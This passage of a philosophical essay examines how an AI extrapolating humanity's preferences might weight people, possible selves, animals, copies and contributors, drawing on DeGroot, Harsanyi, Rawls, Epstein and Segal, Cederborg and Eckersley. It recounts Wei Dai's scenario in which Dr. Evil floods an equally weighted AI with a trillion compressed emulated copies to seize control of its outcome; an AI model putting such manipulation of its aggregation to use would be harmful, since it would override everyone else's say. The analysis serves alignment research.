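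| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.624 |
| Eventually | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The gap shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that, under mild conditions, everyone in DeGroot's model reaches the same opinion, which is a weighted average of the opinions they started with. To find the settled weights, we look for ones that another round of averaging would leave unchanged. If A's settled weight is π and B's is 1 − π, this means that

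$$\pi = 0.8\,\pi + 0.4\,(1 - \pi)$$

so π is 2/3 and B's weight is 1/3. The land's three options then score 0.67, 0.33 and 0.6, and the AI keeps the wilderness.

These weights depend on how much respect each version gets and from whom. *Test-time Collective Prediction* (2021), which uses DeGroot's model to pool the predictions of machine-learning systems, compares this weighting to PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a web page more highly when important pages link to it. In an example with four agents in *Trust-based Multiagent Consensus or Weightings Aggregation* (2020), the settled weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The fourth agent gets 0 because none of the others gives it any respect, however much it respects itself.

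For two versions, A's settled weight is the weight B gives A divided by the sum of the weights they give each other, here 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2). A version can therefore raise its settled weight by giving itself more weight. If A cut the weight it gives B from 0.2 to 0.1, A's settled weight would rise from 2/3 to 0.8. If A gave B nothing, A would end up with all the weight, even if B gave A only 0.01. A fanatical version would override an open-minded one, which is the opposite of what most people would want from extrapolation. If each version gave all its weight to itself, their opinions would never change.

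Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it in effect gives everyone else a weight of zero. He returned to the question in *Consensus, Negotiation and Mediation*, which examines whether blocking agreement in this way can be rational. His charge of dogmatism has some force in a dispute about facts, where at least one other person's opinion is probably evidence. It has less force when A thinks B's values are bad. For example, a version of Fred who has given up hatred need not give any weight to a version who still wants to kill Steve.

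The process also assumes that the weights stay the same from round to round. A could object that it took account of B's views in the first round, and that further rounds count the same respect again. Lehrer and Wagner could reply that B has changed its mind since then, so A is responding to a new opinion. But this reply doesn't show that the new opinion deserves exactly the old weight, or that ordinary averaging is the right way to combine the opinions.

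The settled weights work better as shares in a compromise than as probabilities. If versions A and B are both legitimate, it seems reasonable to ask how much each is willing to concede to the other. But if only one is correct, the mistaken version's opinion is useful only to the extent that it is good evidence about which of them is right.

Someone also has to decide which versions take part. Suppose the AI adds an exact copy of A. A and the copy each split the 0.8 that A gave itself equally between the two of them, and each still gives B 0.2. If B recognises the copy and splits the 0.4 it gave A between them, B's settled weight stays at 1/3. If B treats them as separate advisers and gives each 0.4, leaving 0.2 for itself, its settled weight falls to 0.2. With mutual weighting, the designers don't have to judge A's values against B's, but whoever chooses the versions can still change the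 result.

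## How much weight each person gets

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people with an interest in the land, and the choice is between the wilderness and the city. Extrapolation gives nine versions of Ana, of whom six want the wilderness and three want the city, and one version of Ben, who wants the city. Each version rates the option it wants at 1 and the other at 0. If the AI combines all ten versions in one flat sum with equal weights, Ana gets nine times Ben's weight, and the wilderness wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it averages Ana's versions first and then gives each person half the weight, as the two-level formula does, the city wins by 0.67 to 0.33.

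The flat sum gives Ana more weight if her extrapolation is less settled, and her weight also depends on how finely the AI divides up her possible selves. If the AI stopped distinguishing two versions of her that differ only in their taste in music, her preferences would count for less although nothing about her had changed. When the AI averages over each person's possible selves first, such choices affect only how Ana's own weight is divided among her selves.

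Equal weights still don't guarantee equal influence. Ana's average ratings are 0.67 for the wilderness and 0.33 for the city, so the gap between them is only a third of Ben's. The AI could stretch her averages to run from 0 to 1, and the two options would then tie. Whether it should depends on what the weights of her versions mean. If they are probabilities, the AI is only two-thirds sure of what Ana wants, so her ratings should affect the decision less than Ben's, which it is certain about. If all nine versions are legitimate, it is less clear why being torn should reduce her influence over the land.

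Influence also depends on how a person's utility is spread across the options. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that scales everyone's utility function to the same variance and then maximises the sum. Someone with a very "spiky" utility function can generally outvote several people with more even ones. In the extreme case, Bob gives the maximum utility to exactly one option. With 100 equally likely options, variance scaling makes Bob's favourite worth about 10 units more to him than any other option. The gap is only 2 units for someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, so Bob can outvote five such people, or fifty if there are 10,000 options.

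### Copying people

A possible self may have no complaint if the AI ignores it, but a copy of a person that actually exists may have one. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do almost any job. Such emulations would be cheap to copy, and the copies would diverge and interact with one another. If each copy lives its own life, the case for counting each one separately is much stronger than it was for Ana's nine versions.

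Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, showed how someone could exploit equal weights. In his story, an AI is a week away from extrapolating the preferences of all of humanity, with each person weighted equally. Dr. Evil, who has lost the race to build such an AI, can scan and emulate brains, and plans to upload himself and make a trillion copies. He has storage for only a few hundred, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI doesn't count identical copies separately, he gives each a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so the compressed archive fits in his storage. If there are eight billion other people, their combined share of the total weight falls to about 0.8%.

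The preferences that the copies share still add up in the sum, even though each copy wants to be the one who rules. For example, they may all prefer rule by some Dr. Evil to rule by anybody else.

The AI could treat the copies as versions of one person and average them before adding them to everyone else. That seems right a minute after the copying, and wrong after the copies have spent fifty years in different places with different families. To avoid a sharp cut-off, the AI could discount minds for similarity. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent measurements a set of overlapping ones is worth, and we could apply it to a group of n minds whose similarity s runs from 0 for unrelated minds to 1 for identical ones:

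$$\text{weight} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)s}$$

A trillion copies with a similarity of 0.99 then have a combined weight of about 1.01. But the formula also applies to everyone else. If the average similarity between ordinary people is 0.5, eight billion of them have a combined weight of about 2, and Dr. Evil still holds a third of the total. Any rule that discounts similar minds reduces the combined weight of large groups of like-minded people, so eccentrics get almost as much weight as mass movements.

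The AI could also weight minds by how much computing they do. This would give little weight to a trillion copies in storage, but it would favour whoever can afford the most computers. Alternatively, the AI could count only the people alive at some date before copying became possible. That stops Dr. Evil, but any date favours the groups that had grown fastest before it. A cutoff of 2000 would give some peoples a larger share than a cutoff of 1900, and it is not obvious why growth through having children should count if growth through copying does not.

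The problem could also arise by accident. A scientist might split into a trillion copies for an afternoon, have each one test a hypothesis, and merge them again in the evening. If the AI happened to count people that afternoon, the scientist would control the result.

### Why all living humans

An AI's extrapolation base is the set of people or other beings whose preferences it extrapolates. For CEV, Yudkowsky proposes including everyone now alive and weighting them equally. The defence of this choice on LessWrong is partly the moral argument that someone who builds an AI to serve only their friends is being a jerk to everyone else, and that extrapolating everyone's preferences is about the least jerky thing a builder could do.

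It is also political, because people have less reason to fight over who builds the AI if they can settle in advance whose wishes will count. Before anyone has run the extrapolation, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, unless Carol has reason to think Alice's are closer to her own. Extrapolating everyone is then a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. This works best while nobody can guess the outcome, but members of a small religion already know that most people don't share their faith, and they may expect that to remain true after extrapolation.

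Giving an AI human values does not in itself require including everybody. According to *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a safe AI needs the entire values of at least one human brain, because leaving out even a small part could be disastrous. A single brain would meet that requirement. The essay favours a selected group, but somebody would then have to choose its members. A random sample would avoid favouritism and save computation, but a sample of 10,000 people would almost certainly include nobody from a tribe of 1,000.

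Yudkowsky uses the political argument to justify leaving out the dead. Living people can support or oppose the project, whereas the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, can't object to being left out. If most extrapolated people think it would be fair to include him, they can decide to.

Very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't oppose the project either, so Yudkowsky gives other reasons for including them. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, ignoring the living and powerless seems worse than ignoring the dead, and a base of all living humans is simple to define. But animals and people born later will also live in that future. The children and tribes differ from these other groups mostly in that including them keeps the boundary simple.

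### Whether animals should count directly

Yudkowsky has three objections to including all mammals in the base. First, we could be wrong to think animals matter in this way. If we're right, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, whereas putting animals in the base would make a mistake permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might outvote humanity and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. Third, people disagree about animals, and he thinks it fair that those who care should have to use some of their own influence to protect them.

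As LessWrong points out, the first two replies would equally support extrapolating only the wishes of the people who build the AI, because they could be wrong to include everyone else, and other people's extrapolated wishes might contain some horror. The argument therefore depends on the third reply.

The weighted sum counts how strongly people feel, so a minority that objects to harming animals can outweigh the majority. Suppose 5% of people would each lose 30 units from a practice that hurts animals, and the other 95% would each gain 1. For every hundred people, the losses total 150 and the gains 95, so the AI forbids the practice. If the objectors would each lose only 10, the losses total 50 and the practice continues. In both cases, the animals' suffering counts only through the people who care about it.

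The main objection to leaving animals out is that people might not protect them, even after reflection. If an AI extrapolated only men, on the grounds that men who had thought for long enough would want women to be treated well, it might be right about the men. But nobody would accept the risk when the AI could simply include women. Advocates of counting animals directly think the risk to animals is greater, because people care less about beings unlike themselves and already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for the small benefit of taste. The same argument applies to digital minds, which an AI might create in vast numbers. If reflection would lead people to protect animals anyway, they should give up little by including animals directly. Including them makes the largest difference if reflection would not lead people to protect them.

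This seems to me a strong reason to count animals' welfare, but a weaker one to give each animal equal weight. Insects outnumber people by many millions to one, so with equal weights human wishes would count for almost nothing. To give a hen more weight than a beetle and less than a child, somebody has to judge how much each can suffer or want, and people would dispute that as fiercely as the original question. It is also unclear what a hen would want if it knew everything the AI knew. The AI could avoid that problem, and the danger of tyrannical animals, by counting the hen's welfare in the sum instead of its extrapolated wishes.

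### Other ways to divide the weight

A reader's comment on the LessWrong page describes people who each want a different division. The reader says these people may have no moral argument that settles the matter, but they can certainly quarrel over it. None of the divisions is such a strong Schelling point that nobody could argue for another, and the reader thinks these divisions are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. The table includes the reader's list, weighting by contribution to the project, and the reader's own suggestion in the last row.

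| Who gets weight | Who would gain | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Every living person equally | People with little power now | The powerful may refuse |
| Every creature an AI could extrapolate | Numerous species | Human wishes could almost vanish |
| People in proportion to present influence | The rich and those in office | It preserves existing injustices |
| Everyone who has ever lived | The dead | The AI can't examine their brains |
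| People who would have existed in future generations | Large families and growing populations | Who would have existed depends on a forecast |
| Contributors to the project | Researchers and funders | Contribution has several measures |
| Each party, enough that it has no reason to defect | Whoever could do most damage | It rewards threats |

If the dead were included, people now alive would have less than a tenth of the total weight, since more than 100 billion people have probably been born in the history of our species. Including future people raises a different problem, because the AI's decisions affect who will exist. If it counted the people who would exist under each plan, it could raise the weighted sum by creating easily satisfied people, just as it could by changing existing ones. The proposal in the comment avoids this by counting the people who would otherwise have existed, but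 the AI then has to invent the wishes of people it can only predict.

The reader takes Yudkowsky's political aim more literally than Yudkowsky does, and suggests that if the purpose is to let people cooperate, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems unlikely to avoid conflict. Suppose three laboratories are racing for control of the whole future. Each has a one-third chance of winning, and there is a 50% chance that the race ruins everything for everyone. Each laboratory can therefore expect one sixth of the future by racing. An agreement that gives each of them at least a sixth removes that reason to race, and can leave up to half the future for everyone else.

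In the example, the rule settles only part of the division, because it doesn't determine who gets the other half. The example also shows that laboratories can demand less when the race is more dangerous. But a laboratory that can demand one sixth of the future would want a guaranteed result, and a weight of one sixth in the sum doesn't guarantee one. Version B had a weight of 0.3 and still got nothing it wanted. The rule also gives people influence because they could cause harm, which many would consider the opposite of fairness.

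The reader accepts that an advanced AI might create so much wealth that people who just want to live happy, normal lives wouldn't need to argue about shares. But many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, and these compete for resources, however plentiful those are. One person may want distant galaxies filled with happy people, and another may want them left untouched. The reader compares the AI's builders to someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and doesn't want to be a jerk. That person could redistribute everything equally or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to either choice.

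Someone replied to the comment by pointing to new passages on the selfish majority and on why everyone is included, but doubted that they would satisfy the critic. I think the critic is right that equal weights are not the only natural choice. But equal weighting is a simple rule, which outsiders could check in an AI's instructions more easily than a negotiated schedule of weights. Powerful governments and companies might never agree to it, since negotiation between unequal parties usually leads to an unequal division.

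Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason to spread power widely that doesn't depend on fairness. When more people share power, they have more to gain by trading, and are more likely to spend resources on things everybody values instead of their own idiosyncratic projects. Suppose a unit of resources spent on someone's private project is worth 1 to that person and nothing to others, while a unit spent on a shared project is worth 0.01 to everyone. If ten people have equal shares of the world's resources, each gets 0.1 per unit of the total when everyone spends privately, and 0.01 when everyone spends on the shared project. With a thousand people, private spending gives each of them only 0.001, so the shared project is ten times better for all of them.

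Each of the thousand would still do best by letting the others fund the shared project. Forethought therefore warns against very fragmented government and suggests taxation. In a weighted sum, the AI coordinates people's spending, because with a thousand people a unit spent on the shared project adds 10 to the unweighted total, compared with 1 for a unit spent privately. The argument favours including many people, but it would work nearly as well if some of them had twice the weight of others.

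### The contributors' check

Equal weights could also produce a result that the AI's builders find appalling. Suppose 90% of people, even after the best possible extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and keep them as slaves. The victims would have no weight, because they don't exist yet. As with animals, strong objections from the other 10% could prevent their enslavement, but not if the majority had enough to gain.

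LessWrong describes a safeguard in which a second extrapolation, limited to those who contributed to the project, checks the first:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as if there were no check. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes the worry, because otherwise the check could influence the wishes it is supposed to judge.
2. It then extrapolates the contributors, weighted by their contribution, who may only accept or reject the result. They can't amend it. The AI also removes any thought that the fallback or a fresh start might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
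3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would ignore what others want and how they fare. The contributors vote on this fallback under the same restrictions, and the AI carries it out if they accept.
4. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely, and people rethink the project or follow some other plan they have agreed on.

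Giving the vote to extrapolated contributors rather than actual ones is meant to keep people's present prejudices from deciding everything. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at its plans for the future, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they could overrule it on the spot, they would be acting on prejudices that their extrapolated selves might have outgrown.

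Yudkowsky defends the filter in the fallback as poetic justice, because someone who thinks it acceptable to act alone and disregard others can't consistently object when the builders disregard them. But the filter may fail to exclude the people it was designed to exclude, since someone who would treat all other humans kindly but care nothing for artificial ones might pass it. If most of the 90% are like that, the fallback could permit slavery again, and only the second vote would prevent it.

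The filter also raises the accounting problem from the start of this section, because it can remove some versions of a person and keep others. If it removes three of Ana's nine versions for being ruthless, the remaining six could share her full weight or only two thirds of it. Keeping the full weight treats her as a whole person and ignores the ruthless versions, while reducing it penalizes her for having had them.

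The contributors' weights need a definition too. Yudkowsky suggests some mixture of what each person achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did out of what they could have done. These measures can give very different weights. Suppose someone with $1 billion gives $1 million to the project and a nurse with savings of $10,000 gives $5,000. The billionaire counts for 200 times as much by the amount given, while the nurse counts for 500 times as much by the fraction of their money given.

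The safeguard is a significant departure from equal weighting, because everyone's wishes have equal weight only within limits that the contributors accept, and nobody else can veto the contributors. Yudkowsky argues that people's own power may not be used against them, so fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret having built. That gives the contributors a special claim because of what they did, and supporters of weighting by influence or contribution would argue in the same way. The claim is much smaller in Yudkowsky's version, since a veto can prevent a disaster but can't steer the future towards what the contributors like best. How much smaller depends on what counts as "too horrible", and a group that found every imperfect future intolerable would have far more power than he intends.

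It also weakens one of his replies about animals. If the danger of including them is that their extrapolated wishes might be monstrous, the contributors could check those wishes in the same way. LessWrong raises this possibility and answers that mammals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to proceed, and aren't likely to get angry if it is unfair. That explains why the builders don't need the animals' support, but not why the sum shouldn't directly include the animals' lives.

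### Letting extrapolated people choose the weights

The AI could instead first extrapolate living people's views on who should count and by how much, then use the result in the main extrapolation. If people would, on reflection, want to include animals or the dead, or to treat Dr. Evil's copies as one person, this first stage would reveal it. But the AI would already need weights to combine people's answers in the first stage.

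Suppose extrapolated members of one group would give their own group 70% of the weight, while extrapolated members of a second group would give the first group 40%. If the AI starts with equal weights and averages the answers, the first group gets 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. If it starts by giving the first group 90%, that group gets 67%. The AI could use each result as the starting weights for another round, as in Lehrer and Wagner's model. The first group then ends up with about 57% from either starting point.

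Repetition can therefore remove the effect of the starting weights only among those who start with some weight. Animals that start with none have no answers to include in the average, and get only what people choose to give them. Dr. Evil's trillion copies start with 99% of the weight. Like a fanatical version that gives its rivals no weight, they would end up with everything if everyone else gave them even 1%, and they would keep their 99% if everyone else gave them nothing. To stop them from keeping that 99%, somebody has to decide before the first round that the copies don't count as a trillion people.

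## What a weighted sum does when the versions conflict

A common complaint about averaging is that it produces a compromise nobody wants. LessWrong's page on CEV gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would want an AI to use 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, which both think is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

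Suppose two physicists believe in different figures, and each gives a utility of 1 to an AI that uses their own figure and 0 to an AI that uses any other. With equal weights, the weighted sum of their utility functions gives each physicist's figure 0.5 and the average of the two figures 0, so it would not choose the average. Averaging the figures themselves would produce that compromise whatever the physicists thought of it, but the weighted sum chooses a compromise only if they rate it highly enough.

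### Extreme outcomes and small changes in weight

Versions A and B have so far both rated the mixture of towns and forest at 0.6. Suppose they rate it at 0.4 instead, perhaps because the towns spoil the forest for A and the forest leaves too little room for B. With equal weights, the wilderness and the city each score 0.5 and the mixture scores 0.4. The mixture loses whatever the weights are, because one version always has at least half the weight and its first choice scores at least 0.5. The danger in this case is that the sum gives one side everything, even when the weights are almost equal. If A has a weight of 0.51 and B has 0.49, the AI keeps the wilderness and B gets nothing. Swapping the weights would make the AI build the city, leaving A with nothing.

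Rejecting the mixture is easy to defend. A coin toss between wilderness and city is worth 0.5 to each version, so both prefer it to the mixture. An AI that chose the mixture anyway would override a preference they share.

Reversing the whole outcome because the weights change by 0.02 is harder to defend. It is reasonable if the weights are probabilities, since choosing the slightly less likely option lowers expected utility by only 0.02, but not if they are shares in a compromise.

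How often this happens depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose the AI can divide the land and keep a fraction x of it wild. If A's utility is x and B's is 1 − x, every acre matters equally to both, and a weight of 0.51 gets A the whole tract. But if the first acres matter most, so that A's utility is √x and B's is √(1 − x), the total is highest when

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

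where p is A's weight. A then gets 52% of the land at a weight of 0.51 and 84% at a weight of 0.7. A small change in the weights moves the boundary a little.

Conflicts are also less severe when the AI has more than one thing to decide. Suppose there are two tracts, and A wants both left wild while B wants both built on. A values getting its way at 0.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south, and B values it at 0.2 in the north and 0.8 in the south. For any weight between 0.2 and 0.8, the AI keeps the north wild and builds on the south, and each version gets 0.8. Under the weighted sum, the losing version does worst when there is a single choice, the versions care about it equally, and neither sees much value in a compromise.

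### What remains after opposed preferences cancel

When strong preferences cancel out, weak ones can determine the result. Suppose A and B each have a weight of 0.49, and a third version, C, has 0.02. C doesn't care what happens to the land but prefers the city's road signs by 0.01. The wilderness scores 0.49 and the city scores 0.4902. The difference comes entirely from the road signs, and it is enough for the AI to build the city.

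Something has to break a tie, though, and a preference that nobody opposes is a better reason than none.

A more serious problem is that the total hides the conflict. Suppose A rates a plan at +10 and B rates it at −10, while both rate a second plan at 0. With equal weights, both plans total 0, although the person is torn about the first and indifferent to the second. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley describes a similar confusion in systems that learn from human feedback. When people say they can't choose between two outcomes, he writes, these systems treat the answer either as containing no information or as a sign that the outcomes are about equally good. He thinks people sometimes mean that they are torn between aims they cannot trade against each other.

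An AI could deal with part of this problem by keeping the separate scores as well as the total. If there were large scores with opposite signs, the AI would have a reason to consult the person or wait, even if the total did not favor any plan.

### Versions that care enormously

Suppose A has a weight of 0.01 and rates the wilderness at 1,000 and the city at 0, while B has a weight of 0.99 and rates the city at 1 and the wilderness at 0. The wilderness wins by 10 to 0.99. Reducing A's weight to one in a million would change the result, but raising its rating of the wilderness to a million would change it back. If utilities have no upper limit, the most extreme version can decide the result, however unlikely it is, and an AI that extrapolates more versions is likely to find more extreme ones.

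Perhaps A should win, if it really cares a thousand times as much. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, argues that intensely felt desires deserve higher priority, and that willingness to take risks is one sign of intensity. His example is a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but the man must value winning it at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing the $5. He may need the money for a deposit on a car.

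But this, like Harsanyi's example of the person who risks their life for an education, compares one person's desires only with each other, so it can't show that A cares more about the land than B does.

Range scaling, which sets each version's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, would let B win by 0.99 to 0.01. It works only if A has a best outcome. If every extra square mile of forest adds the same utility for A, there is no maximum to divide by. The AI could replace A's function with one that levels off, such as 1 − 2^(−n/1000) for n square miles, but that would change A's choices. The original A would give up a certain 10,000 square miles for a 99.9% chance of 20,000. Under the new function, the certain 10,000 has a utility of 0.99902 and the gamble only 0.99900, so the AI would turn down the gamble on A's behalf, even though it offers almost twice as much expected forest.

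Ignoring every version whose weight is below some minimum is simpler, but the result depends on how finely the AI divides the versions. With a minimum of 0.02, a fanatic with a weight of 0.03 would count, but three slightly different fanatics with weights of 0.01 each would not.

### Tossing a coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that a weighted sum assigns no value to the fairness of a coin toss. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out a rule that does. They keep the Pareto condition but weaken the independence axiom for the combined ranking. They also require that, when two options are tied overall and people disagree about which is better, an even coin toss between them must be better than either option.

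Their theorem shows that the combined ranking must then be a quadratic function of the expected utilities, which means that the formula contains squares and products. One example for two parties is

$$W = \lambda(u_1^2 + u_2^2) + 2u_1u_2$$

with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, W is the square of u₁ + u₂ and ranks options exactly as the sum does when utilities are positive. If λ is 0.5, giving one party a benefit worth 1 scores 0.5. A toss gives each party an expected 0.5 and scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so it is better.

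This rule also avoids the sudden reversal in the land example. If we multiply A's utilities by 0.51 and B's by 0.49 before applying it, the best plan is a lottery with a 52% chance of wilderness. Swapping the weights lowers the chance to 48%. However, the rule's result depends on the zero point of each utility function as well as the unit, so the AI needs more information about how the versions compare.

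An obvious objection to preferring a coin toss is that the AI would seem to have a reason to toss again as soon as it saw the result, so it would never act. Epstein and Segal reply that a person who has had a fair chance and lost no longer has the same claim. Their example has two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to each person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The rule multiplies the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7, and the product is 49.

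Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the AI applies the rule afresh, it breaks the plan and gives both units of money to person 2, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. To keep to the plan, it must include what each person would have received if the coin had landed the other way, which was 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. The plan then scores (12 + 2)/2 × (2 + 12)/2 = 49, and giving person 2 all the money scores (10 + 2)/2 × (3 + 12)/2 = 45. This is consistent, but the AI has to keep a record of what could have happened as well as what did, and somebody has to decide when that record begins.

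Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. Epstein and Segal report that he doubted lotteries make anything fairer, and that he asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people, for example, would think it an improvement to redistribute everyone's genes at random. Epstein and Segal agree about the genes, but they think their rule can explain why. Before birth everyone had a chance at every set of genes, so a second draw need not add any fairness. They also point out that lotteries have other uses, such as preventing corruption and prejudice. After the crew of an overloaded longboat threw passengers overboard in 1841, a judge held that the crew should have drawn lots.

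Harsanyi's remark about nature seems more convincing for versions of one person. If chance will determine whether the landowner becomes A or B, an AI that wanted to give both versions a chance might be able to skip the coin toss and wait to see which one the landowner becomes.

In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show that the sum also gives no weight to another kind of equality. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under a second plan, the toss decides which one gets the fruit they like and which one gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of a coconut under either plan, so the Pareto condition makes the plans equally good, even though only the first always treats Ann and Bob alike. Some critics therefore accept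 the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles, which gives someone who cares about fairness an alternative to rejecting independence.

### The separateness of persons

The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up utilities treats a society as if it were one person. It makes sense for me to spend a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because I get the benefit. If you have the painful hour and I avoid the toothache, the total may be the same, but you get no benefit in return for your pain.

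Harsanyi thought that he and Rawls started from almost the same place, since both imagine choosing a society without knowing which position in it one will occupy. In the chapter on rational behaviour, Harsanyi says that Rawls went wrong by choosing the society whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other, which Harsanyi calls a "highly irrational decision rule". Suppose that in one society 99 people have a utility of 10 and one has 1, while in another all hundred have 2. Rawls's rule selects the second society, although someone with an equal chance of being anyone would expect a utility of 9.91 in the first and 2 in the second.

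That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Harsanyi's gamble treats a hundred lives as a hundred possible fates of one chooser, but once the society exists, one person has the bad life and doesn't benefit from the other 99 lives.

A and B, however, are possible futures of one person, so Harsanyi's gamble describes them better than it describes a society. If the AI builds the city and the landowner then turns into A, A has to live with it and gains nothing from the fact that B would have been pleased. But anyone who takes a gamble and loses is in the same position. The landowner accepted a risk to their own future, and nobody else benefited from it.

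Selves at different times of life are a harder case, because each of them does exist. Rawls allows one person to trade a loss now for a gain later. On Parfit's view, a person's self in forty years may be a little like another person, which makes it harder to justify imposing losses on that self to benefit the present one.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to the outer sum in the two-level formula, which combines people, than to the inner sum, which combines one person's versions. An AI could average each person's versions and then combine people with a rule that gives some weight to fairness, such as Epstein and Segal's. The formula would no longer reduce to a single weighted sum, but there is no strong reason to want it to.

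### Preferences that other people suffer

A weighted sum counts cruel preferences along with all the others. Suppose a million people think heretics deserve punishment, and there is only one heretic. Each believer would gain 0.01 from the punishment, and the heretic would lose 1,000. The gains add up to 10,000, so the AI punishes the heretic. Limiting utilities, which restrains fanatical versions, makes this problem worse. If every utility must lie between 0 and 1, the heretic can lose at most 1, and 101 believers who gain 0.01 each outweigh that.

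The sum is better at resisting a small group with extreme wishes. In a note added to the LessWrong page in 2023, Yudkowsky considers a population in which 1% would like to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For every hundred people, creating hell would add 1 to the sum and subtract 9,900. He was concerned about negotiation, where such a group could extort concessions.

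Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the sum, while still counting the same person's other preferences. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

This exclusion conflicts with one of Harsanyi's own axioms, which says that an option is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Suppose a sadist wants to keep a secret film of a cruelty committed long ago, and nobody else has any preference about it. The axiom implies that keeping the film is better, but an AI that has removed the sadist's malice from the sum is indifferent. Harsanyi could apply the axiom only to the preferences left after the exclusion, but the theorem would then give no guidance on what to exclude.

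It is also difficult to say which preferences are hostile. People who want to punish heretics may feel no malice and sincerely believe that justice requires it, as others believe about imprisoning murderers. An AI that excluded only preferences motivated by malice might still count the wish to punish heretics. If it excluded every wish that somebody be worse off, it would ignore the desire to see murderers punished, though it could still count people's fear of murder. If it excluded every wish about other people or animals, it would also ignore kind wishes, including the strong objections of the few who want to protect farm animals.

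Even when a motive is plainly hostile, the AI has to separate it from the person's other motives. Suppose B gives the city a utility of 1, partly because people need homes and partly to annoy conservationists. B's utility function contains only the 1, not the reasons for it. To remove the spite, the AI must work out how B would rate the city if B didn't want to annoy conservationists, which is another extrapolation and may have more than one result.

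### Cederborg's objection

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg argues that hostile preferences are only part of the problem. He considers any AI that does what a group wants, including one that maximises a sum over everyone. Steve, an ordinary member of the group, is one person among billions, so he has almost no influence over the AI's preferences about what happens to him. Cederborg thinks Steve's safety depends mainly on those preferences, because a clever AI could find ways around most restrictions.

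Cederborg illustrates this with the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes it. Everyone else wants him to change, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave's mind. Cederborg proposes that each person should have meaningful influence over the preferences an AI adopts about them. An AI that gave people this influence would leave Dave alone, so Cederborg concludes that no AI can both give people this influence and do what a group wants.

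The weighted sum can override Dave even though he probably cares about his own mind far more than strangers do. If eight billion people each care only a billionth as much as he does, they outweigh him by eight to one. Dave is safe only if most people don't care at all or want to leave others alone. Many people do value autonomy, and the sum would count that, but Dave's safety would then depend on their goodwill.

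Giving people control over themselves can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose Dave and Steve each gain 1 from their own annoying habit and lose 2 from the other's. If each decides only about himself, both keep their habits and end up at −1. Both would prefer that neither had a habit, which is worth 0 to each and is also what the sum would choose. Cederborg asks for meaningful influence rather than an absolute veto, so his proposal may leave room for Dave and Steve to make a deal. It would still need a way to tell which preferences are about Dave, since Steve's wish for a quiet office is partly a wish about Dave.

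Cederborg also denies that a better formula would reveal what humanity really wants. He compares a group and its members to a man called Gregg and his cells. Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and let his cells die, and this would not show that anyone had misunderstood him. An AI could likewise do what a group wants and still be terrible for the people in it. When we extrapolate one person, such as the landowner, we start with somebody who already has wishes and can object that the AI has combined A and B badly. Humanity as a whole can't object in this way to a sum over everyone, because billions of people have no joint wishes until someone chooses a way to settle their disagreements, including those about how to settle disagreements.

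### Eckersley's argument against a complete ranking

A weighted sum gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes or declares them equal. Eckersley thinks an AI that makes high-stakes decisions shouldn't have such a complete ranking. He bases this on theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that certain attractive principles can't all be true. In the simplest of the theorems, the conflict comes from a chain of comparisons like this one:

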